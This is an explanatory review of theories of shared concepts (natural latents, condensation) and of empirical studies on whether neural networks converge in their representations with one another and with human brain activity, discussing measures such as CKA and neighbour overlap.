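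One reader replied that this might be how things should work, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers describe the whole brain. That seems right, and it would help a teacher. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that agents who make different predictions can in principle settle their disagreement by experiment. In the cable example, comparing the first hundred bits of input and output would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that stay closer together when predictions differ slightly, though the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

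A teacher may therefore first have to show the learner that there is a pattern to explain. Once the learner predicts X₁ and X₂ as well as the AI does, the theorem applies, even if the AI predicts everything else far better. In the two-bit example, a dozen or so pairs would probably be enough, provided the learner compared the right bits. Teaching the pattern would be much harder if the AI's advantage came from faint regularities spread over millions of records, because no person could look through enough of them to see it.

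Even a learner who predicts as well as the AI may not have its concept. The theorem counts raw data as a mediator, and its proof relies on this so that Bob can use X₁ itself. Suppose a harbour clerk predicts the tides at one port by looking up similar stretches in a huge table of past tides at another. The highest tides come when the sun, moon and earth are roughly in line, so either port's records, including the clerk's table, approximately determine when that happens. But the clerk may never have connected the tides with the moon, and so couldn't apply the concept to an eclipse.

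Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect real minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every mediator contains all the information in it. A mind that can carry only limited information from one part of its reasoning to another should therefore tend to use it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, which suits a mind whose conclusions must not depend on any single observation. Wentworth and Lorell offer this argument as an intuition, without proof. It explains why minds would converge on the same concepts better than it explains how one mind could teach another, since a person who already used the natural latent would have nothing to learn.

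The most serious gap is that the theorem puts no limit on how hard it is to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. Suppose the shared part were a long string instead of the single bit a, and Bob stored it only in scrambled form, using the one-way permutation that Erik and colleagues describe. Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but neither of them could compute that function.

A function that is easy to compute can still take too many examples to learn. If Bob's latent is 30 bits long, it has about a billion possible values. With no clue to which of its features matter, he might have to see Alice's answer for most of those values before he could predict the rest. In the two-bit example, by contrast, someone who stores a and c₁ only has to learn to ignore c₁, and a few cases are enough. How easily a function can be taught depends on whether it is simple in terms the learner already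 uses, and the definition of a natural latent doesn't ensure that it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that two parties who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals better with the problem of raw data. In his review *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the theory using an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. Information needed for several questions should go into a shared notebook, so that nobody fetches it twice, but that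 notebook should leave out anything needed for only one of them.

In the two-bit example, the questions are "what is X₁?" and "what is X₂?". The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to fetch.

| How the information is filed | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in a shared notebook, c₁ and c₂ in their own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ in separate notebooks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All of X₁ in a shared notebook, c₂ in its own | 2 | 3 | 3 |

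Only the first arrangement minimises how much the clerk fetches for every visitor. If X₁ and X₂ are kept whole, the clerk fetches a twice, and if all of X₁ goes in the shared notebook, the clerk fetches c₁ for visitors who don't need it. The translation theorem allows Bob to use X₁ as his latent, but this choice scores worse under condensation, which makes condensation closer to the ordinary idea of having a concept.

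Eisenstat proved that when two systems condense the same data perfectly, their notebooks correspond in the following way. For any group of questions, the notebooks in one system whose tags include all of those questions together determine the notebooks in the other system whose tags do. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang, in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), showed that agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which the natural latent goes into the notebook with every tag and everything else goes into notebooks with one tag each.

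Condensation also allows levels in between. Gillen and Chiang give the example of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two larger groups. A good condensation has a notebook for each cluster's centre, another for each group's centre, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. A model that generates each point from all the previous ones is perfectly efficient for someone who asks about every point, but very inefficient for someone who asks about only a few. Human concepts are often nested like this, so the theory covers more of them than a single latent can.

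But the requirements are strict. In a perfect condensation, any single observation that a shared notebook bears on must determine the notebook's contents, which is redundancy again. Demski notes that some data have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. The result also depends on letting visitors ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked only one, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to every question, with no shared concepts. Demski finds the rules about questions and tags hard to justify except by the results they lead to.

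Like the translation theorem, the theory doesn't count computation, so a notebook that took the clerks a century to decipher would score as well as one that a child could read. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski observes that both theories start with minds that already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and aim to derive more abstract agreement from that. According to Demski's earlier review, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory treats concepts as too objective, and prefers to look for what different agents have in common. But once the questions are fixed, the mathematics of condensation picks out one correct set of concepts. People who have never had reason to ask an AI's questions would have no need to organize their knowledge as it does.

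A series that began in 2026 with *Research directions in condensation* relaxes the requirements. In what it calls almost perfect condensation, a concept need only be recoverable from any sufficiently large set of the observations it bears on. In one example, each observation is the sum of a roll of two dice from a bag of loaded dice. It takes many sums together to work out how a die is loaded. If the concepts in two such systems are distinct enough from one another, they match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

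The essay illustrates the looser relation with a random walk. Two people summarise the same long walk by recording the walker's position, each at a different set of moments. No record in one summary matches a record in the other, but a few records from one are enough to estimate any of the broader ones in the other fairly well. A teacher could use this relation, because a definition explains an unfamiliar concept by combining a few familiar ones. The essay acknowledges that the examples so far are artificial. Nobody has shown that the concepts of a capable AI have this structure.

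Some empirical work has started. In *Elementary condensation* (2026), Kirchner scored features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. Most came from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features of which only a few are active at a time, or from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. In another test, the shared concept was which of 50 words had begun a prompt. Principal component analysis did better on this test because the autoencoder had split the concept into fragments such as "the first word is *gym*".

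These results suggest that the score measures something real about how well a set of features fits the data. They are not evidence that different minds will find the same concepts, because Kirchner did not check whether two representations with good scores agree. He proposes testing this by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

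## Whether AI models converge on the same representations

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two minds' concepts should match. Whether real learners meet those conditions is an empirical question, and it is easiest to study in neural networks because researchers can inspect every number inside them. Researchers compare the representations of networks that different teams trained separately, often on different data. The results have led to a long argument, much of it about how to measure similarity.

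### How to compare two networks

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs, or matching ones such as a photograph and its caption, and checking how similarly the networks arrange them. Two arrangements can match perfectly even if one is a rotated copy of the other. Comparing the networks unit by unit wouldn't work, because the fiftieth unit of one need not correspond to the fiftieth unit of the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units.

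One common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, it lists the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it in each network, then calculates the fraction that the two lists share. Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same on a line. Suppose network A places five words at cat 0, dog 1, horse 3, car 7 and bus 8, while network B places them at cat 0, dog 1, car 4, horse 6 and bus 9. With k = 2, the lists are as follows.

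| Word | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse | dog, car | 1 |
| dog | cat, horse | cat, car | 1 |
| horse | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | bus, horse | horse, dog | 1 |
| bus | car, horse | horse, car | 2 |

The lists share 5 of 10 entries, so the overlap is 0.5, which is the average score expected by chance. If someone shuffled the words in network B, its list for "cat" would be equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs of the other four words. One pair contains both of A's neighbours, four contain one of them and one contains neither, so on average B's list would share one of its two entries with A's.

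For n inputs and k neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1). A typical test uses 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. An overlap of 0.15 in that test is therefore much stronger evidence than an overlap of 0.5 in the example.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses more information. It starts with a table for each network that lists the similarity of every pair of inputs, calculated by subtracting the average representation and then taking the dot product of the two that remain. If the tables are K_A and K_B, then

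CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. CKA is a global measure because it covers distant pairs as well as close ones. It also depends on the sizes of the similarities, not just their order. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching the distances unevenly while keeping their order can lower CKA, even though every neighbour list stays the same.

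The CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance is roughly their effective dimension (the number of directions over which a network's activity spreads) divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.1, and two with an effective dimension of 500 would score about 0.5. Larger networks usually have wider layers, which can raise their effective dimension, so CKA can rise with size even if the networks have nothing in common.

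Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks give 100 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest of 1,600 would tend to be higher than the highest of 100.

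Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems by calibrating the scores. They shuffle the pairing of the inputs many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best layers. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.2 and zero if τ is 0.6.

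A different kind of test replaces part of one network's internal state with part of another's and checks whether the first network still works. Unlike a similarity score, this shows whether one network can use what the other has encoded.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of this work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024). The paper proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are like different shadows of the same world.

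Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to come close to the best solution. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a related argument about networks that learn the same task, and concludes that two minimal solutions to a hard task must have closely matching representations.

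They also worked out what an idealised learner would do if it were trained to recognise which observations occur together. The similarity it assigns to two events a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by coincidence. If plates and forks appear together eight times as often as independent events would, their similarity is three bits. This number depends on the world and not on the learner, so a network that learned from photographs and one that learned from sentences should arrive at the same value, provided photographs and sentences record the same events equally well. That is a large proviso, since people write about some things far more often than they photograph them.

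Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at language, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's nearest neighbours among the images. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) later measured an overlap of 0.154 on the same benchmark between Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, and DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images. This means the two share about 1.5 of their ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. It is striking that a model trained on text matches a vision network at all, but such a modest overlap is far from a common ontology.

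The trend was also much weaker under other measures. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

### What survives calibration

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things rather than one overall form. Networks trained on video showed the same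 pattern.

Bangachev and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why inputs can have the same neighbours in different networks but different distances between them. Suppose each input has a few of a very large number of possible attributes, such as "animal", "striped" and "outdoors", and a network encodes each attribute as a direction. Inputs that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any good network, but one network may encode "striped" more strongly than another, which changes the distances. In support of this, they found that the features sparse autoencoders extract from different networks often match better than the original representations do.

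They also found that language models' representations match better for common words than for rare ones. The mismatch is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error in an average shrinks with sample size. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for concepts with plenty of examples, and weaker for concepts that people lack, since these presumably seldom appear in text that people wrote.

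In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap mixes up two differences, because CKA is both more global and stricter, requiring distances to match. To separate them, they used each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. More capable models shared more of these links even after calibration, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. They inferred that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree still mostly measures local overlap.

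In October 2026, Shi and colleagues objected mainly to the calibration itself. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the layer with the highest chance level determines the threshold for the best match, even if that match occurs in another layer. Suppose a small model's best CKA score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model's best score is 0.50, but one of its other layers has spread-out activity that raises the threshold to 0.35. The larger model's calibrated score is then 0.23, lower than the small model's even though its best match is better.

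They tested this on four families of language models, each in several sizes. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with various vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

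That seems right, but their results don't establish global convergence either. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data, a technical choice that has nothing to do with concepts. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layer reversed to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the measure that survives calibration.

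Neighbour overlap between vision and language models also depends on the number of images tested. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that it drops sharply on much larger sets of images. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But chance overlap fell by a much larger factor, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the median rose from roughly twice the chance level to fourteen times it.

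The overlap falls because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much more like it in a larger set. With a few hundred images, two networks match if both place a photograph of a dog near other dogs, but with many thousands they have to agree on which of hundreds of dogs are most like the one in the photograph. Vision and language models evidently share broad groupings more than fine distinctions.

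Two networks can learn the same thing and still get a low similarity score. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Such a network can double every number in its compressed version and halve the connections that read it without changing its output. It can also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the distances. In their experiments, pairs of networks trained in the plainest way never matched closely in distances, however many examples they had. Pairs trained with a standard penalty on large connection strengths matched reliably, although the networks had solved the same problem in both cases.

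### Untrained networks

Calibration compares networks with shuffled versions of themselves. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) made a more demanding comparison, with untrained networks. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models and to copies of those models with random connections. On both measures, the untrained models were more similar to one another than the trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435.

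These are raw scores, so chance similarity may account for part of the CKA figures. It can't account for the overlap, because chance would give less than 1 percent with five neighbours among 800 problems. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' shared design. All of them are transformers, the standard type of network for language, and even a random transformer combines the words of its input in a characteristic way. Two random transformers presumably group problems by superficial properties such as wording.

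*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that design matters. Whether two models were of the same general type predicted their similarity, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), better than whether they shared a developer or training data. Neighbour overlap, another measure of similarity, gave no clear answer.

Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, whereas the Platonic hypothesis implies that it makes them more similar. Their result is still compatible with the hypothesis's main claim, which is that trained models become more similar as they become more capable. The result is also weaker evidence against convergence between vision and language models. Two untrained language models receive the same words, but untrained vision and language models have no input in common, so there is little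 reason for them to group photographs and captions in the same way. The result does mean that high similarity between two language models is weak evidence that either has learned a concept from the world.

### A theorem and its conditions

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published a proof that separately trained networks must converge under certain ideal conditions. The proof covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn from pairs of inputs. Training makes the representations of the two inputs in a pair similar, and keeps the representations as a whole spread out so that the network can't give every input the same one.

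Suppose the world has only four states, two kitchens and two beaches. One network learns from photographs and another from written descriptions. In both cases, each training pair matches a kitchen with itself or the other kitchen, or a beach with itself or the other beach. Each network represents an input with one number, and the numbers must average zero and have a fixed spread. The best solution gives both kitchens +1 and both beaches −1, or the reverse. The two networks therefore end up with the same representation, except that the signs may be reversed.

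The general proof follows the same reasoning.

1. Each photograph corresponds to exactly one state of the world, and so does each description. Photographs and descriptions are therefore two sets of labels for the same states.
2. If the training pairs join the same states equally often in both cases, the two networks face the same mathematical problem.
3. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, and both networks find it, their representations differ only by a rotation Q. For every state z, f_image(photograph of z) = Q × f_text(description of z).

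Real data do not meet these conditions. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so it doesn't determine the state. Two sets of training pairs never join exactly the same states, and no network has unlimited data. Balestriero and LeCun prove a second theorem that limits the mismatch when the two sets of pairs differ. The limit is higher when the sets differ more, and lower when the main distinctions in the data stand out clearly from the minor ones. This suggests that broad distinctions, such as between a kitchen and a beach, should match more reliably than fine ones, which fits the results from larger sets of images.

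Uniqueness is the most doubtful condition. In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (November 2026) considered what happens if both members of every pair show the same state, such as two photographs of the first kitchen. Nothing in training then connects the two kitchens. One network could give both kitchens +1 and both beaches −1, while another gave the first kitchen and first beach +1 and the second kitchen and second beach −1. Both solutions are perfect, yet the two networks' outputs are completely uncorrelated.

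Balestriero and LeCun invite this objection by describing good training pairs in their introduction as two observations of one scene, but their formal definition also allows pairs from different, related scenes. Under that definition, the theorem holds if the pairs make the solution unique. Li argues that their experiments don't show that real pairs do this. In an earlier proof for a different type of network, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) found that most of the best solutions don't give different networks the same representations, but that the standard training method leads networks to the ones that do. Convergence may therefore depend on the training method as much as on the world the network learns about.

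The experiments are informative even if the theorem doesn't cover them. Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on pairs of texts describing the same image, then measured their neighbour overlap with DINOv2. The overlap was 0.109 after 21.6 million samples. A network trained on the same texts to predict the next word, as ordinary language models are, needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. With 900 million samples, a paired network with 109 million adjustable connections reached 0.184, well above Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many connections.

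Balestriero and LeCun attribute the difference to what the two texts in a pair have in common. Two descriptions of one image share only the scene. The beginning and continuation of a document share a subject, but also the author's vocabulary and style, which no photograph contains. A network that uses some of its dimensions for style has fewer left for the scene.

If they are right, size contributes much less to convergence than what training links together. This gives some support to the convergence premise for things that people both photograph and describe, but much less for an AI whose most important training has no such link to human descriptions.

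### Swapping states between models

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, Stanford, November 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's representations. A model given the words "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's internal state at the word "France", converted it, and put it in place of the first model's state at "Germany". The swap worked if the answer changed to "Paris".

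The conversion is very simple. If z_A is the state from the donor model, the recipient receives

z_B = μ_B + s × R(z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, and then tested the conversion on subjects that had played no part in the calculation. They used 12 models from eight families, in 20 pairs, and a total of 8,800 facts about matters such as capitals and authors.

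The median success rate was 41 percent. Swapping in the recipient's own state for "France" had a median success rate of only 55 percent, so a state from another model worked about three quarters as well as a native one. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded more than 2.2 percent of the time. More flexible conversions rarely did better, and a small neural network trained to do the conversion did significantly better in just one of the 20 pairs.

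Converting states by rotation moves them all together and can't rearrange them. If "France" ends up in the right place, the two models must already have had similar arrangements of countries, authors and so on. Converting a state from one model to a second and then to a third worked almost as well as converting it directly, which would be surprising if each pair of models matched for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues also got about three quarters of the full success rate using only 256 directions per model, so much of what the models share lies in a small part of their representations.

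Swapping also addresses an objection to similarity scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or something broader. So even if two networks have the same correlations, we may not know what either represents. Landau and Keren recommend looking at what the rest of the system does with a state. In the Stanford experiment, the recipient's later layers used the transferred state to look up the capital of France, which is good evidence that the state represented France in both models.

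But the donor supplied only the cue. The recipient already had the fact that Paris is the capital of France stored in its own connections, and the swap could not have produced a fact it had never learned. Cheng and colleagues also report that a converted state recovered 18 percent of what they call dark memories, facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. Those facts were also already in the recipient. The experiment therefore shows that familiar factual concepts are partly interchangeable between language models, all of which learned from large amounts of human text, but it does not show one model acquiring a new concept from another.

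### Reasoning and unlike learners

Unlike recalling a capital, judging a plan usually takes many steps, so it matters where in a model the similarity occurs. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell, from the internal state, whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models apparently encode a problem in similar ways and then diverge as they work towards an answer.

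They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This kind of convergence can't be a sign that the models have learned the same truth. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, but it agrees with the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. If it is right, mathematics would be a favourable case for shared concepts.

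Some information that helps with reasoning transfers between models. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a trained bridge that passes internal states from a large model, Qwen3-30B, to a small one, Qwen3-4B. The small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 84.6 to 88.05 percent, close to the large model's 88.65 percent. Solving these problems takes more than recalling a fact, but the two models belong to the same family, and the researchers trained the bridge to improve the small model's answers.

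The part of a representation that transfers between more varied models may be the less useful part. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 vision and language networks and separated their representations into two components. A simple linear conversion could match the component that carried meanings common to the networks, but not the one that was associated with each network's particular capabilities. If this is also true of superhuman systems, the concepts behind their extra ability will be the least likely to match those of other systems.

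Nearly all of these experiments compare transformers with other transformers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) included one exception in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict how simple simulated scenes would change after an action, giving each network a different ready-made vision system. The networks with transformer vision systems grew more alike during training, but the one with ResNet, an older design, stayed different. It was also much worse at several of the tasks, so the difference may be due to its poor performance as well as its design.

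A difference in ability could be enough to make two learners form different representations. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* explains mathematically why large models converge. As data accumulate, any model flexible enough to fit them well is forced towards the same underlying function. But the paper also includes a "disunion theorem", which states that models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, and that more data separates them further. On this account, two very capable AIs could learn the same concepts while a less capable learner with the same data learned different ones.

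## Whether AI models converge with human minds and brains

Convergence among AI models helps a human supervisor only if the models also converge with people. Models could converge with one another and still differ from people, whose brains evolved and who learn language from far fewer words than models do.

### How to compare a model with a person

Most researchers measure how well a model's internal activity predicts a brain's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies of language models that used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of nerve activity. Of these studies, 22 measured prediction in roughly this way.

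1. People lie in a scanner and listen to stories, or read them, while the scanner records a signal from each small cube of brain tissue.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and record its internal state at each point.
3. They fit a linear map, which predicts the signal in each cube as a weighted sum of the model's numbers. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity, so many studies use the model's states from about two to eight seconds earlier.
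4. They use the map to predict responses to stories that played no part in the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, the researchers fitted their maps on 95 stories and tested them on three others. Scanning takes a long time, so such studies often involve few people. The recordings in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) come from three people who listened to many stories, 49 who heard *The Little Prince* and ten who read short passages.

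Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the noise by splitting repeated recordings in half and checking how well the halves agree. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) gives a correction,

share of variance explained = (r / √(R_p × R_o))²

where r is the raw correlation and R_p and R_o are the reliabilities of the predicted and observed responses. If r is 0.6, R_p is 1 and R_o is 0.64, the model explains 56 percent of the variance that any model could explain, whereas squaring the raw correlation would give only 36 percent. Studies of vision often use monkeys, because electrodes can record directly from neurons in their inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps them recognise objects.

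The other main test compares human and model judgments. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers then calculate how similar each pair is according to the model, and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and car, and 0.2 for cat and car, the model's choice is the car. Guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time. This test needs no fitted map, so the method itself is less likely to create a match.

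### What 162 vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used both tests. They wanted to know what networks agree about as well as how much they agree. They took 162 vision networks of very different designs and gave each one 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they made a table of how similar every pair of photographs was, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and the weights together approximately reproduce the table:

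similarity of i and j ≈ w_i1 × w_j1 + w_i2 × w_j2 + … + w_i50 × w_j50

If the photographs with the highest weights on a dimension all show animals, the dimension probably relates to animals. If a tiger had a weight of 0.9 on it and a horse had 0.8, the dimension would add 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to their similarity.

The researchers then matched the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network so as to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance. Scores across all 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on a single network agreed at a median of only 0.84, so the highest score was 64 percent of the achievable maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero, which is reassuring because Usama and Chang had found that untrained language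 models were more alike than trained ones.

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People found nothing in common for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4 percent of the most universal. About 80 percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning, sometimes together with appearance. An analysis of the weights, which didn't depend on people's judgments, found the same pattern. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78 percent of the variation in weights was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71 percent was between photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour or viewpoint, for example.

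Networks whose dimensions were more universal on average also better predicted IT activity in two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). To test whether the universal dimensions were responsible, Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted IT activity better and matched 42 percent of people's choices, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. Extra training to match human similarity judgments increased universality in eight of the nine networks examined.

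This is some of the best evidence that people can understand what machines have in common. But the high correlations only show which networks are most like people, not that any network is very like them, and 42 percent is not far above chance. Most of the shared structure also concerns kinds of object that people already have words for. The less universal dimensions contributed just as much to the networks' similarity tables, and the study doesn't show whether the ones people couldn't interpret are accidents of training or real regularities that people don't notice.

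The results also fit poorly with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which ties convergence to ability. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy at classifying images predicted its universality, and its design made no clear difference. The task it was trained on mattered more. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. This fits Wentworth's view that a mind's goals influence which of the available abstractions it picks up.

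Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their networks were built for tasks people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects. When they switched to cluttered scenes with unusual viewpoints, the ranking of networks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.81). Centred objects and tidy backgrounds are therefore not the whole explanation, although people still chose the objects in the new scenes.

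### Language models and brains

There is more evidence on language models, but it is harder to interpret. In research by Antonello and colleagues, described in a review by López-Cardona and colleagues, each tenfold increase in a model's size raised its brain score by about the same amount. In another of the reviewed studies, which covered 25 models, training a model to follow instructions improved its match with the brain by an average of 6 percent. Both findings suggest that better models are more like humans.

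However, a larger model also gives the linear map more numbers to combine, which can improve predictions even if the model has learned nothing. To test this, Lin and colleagues counted only what a trained model could predict and an untrained copy with the same design and number of dimensions could not. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed. Similarly, a study that compared models of equal size found no significant benefit from training them to follow instructions.

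Models also stop becoming more brain-like quite early in training. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved next-word prediction but not the match to brains. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the claim that larger and more capable models match brains better. That seems too strong, because in these results most of the similarity appears long before a model becomes especially capable.

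Some of the similarity survives strict controls. Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for skill at next-word prediction, and found that models still predicted activity in the brain's language regions. Antonello and Cheng found that brain scores rise during training as the middle layers build representations that combine several pieces of information. So the match is unlikely to come entirely from the number of dimensions.

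Models that process more than text also predict brain activity well. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that process video, sound and text together. Predictions from the models' internal states ranked first on unfamiliar material in the Algonauts 2025 brain-prediction contest. They traced the match between models and brains to a small set of features, and removing these weakened the predictions in all three models they tested.

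Zhang and colleagues also tested whether brain data could improve the models. They added seven components to the models, one for each of seven networks in the human cortex, and trained each component on brain data first. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 6.42 percentage points. In a related test, matching each brain network with its own component worked better than shuffling the assignments, at least on questions similar to those in training. This suggests that the brain's division of labour can help a model in ways that extra capacity alone does not.

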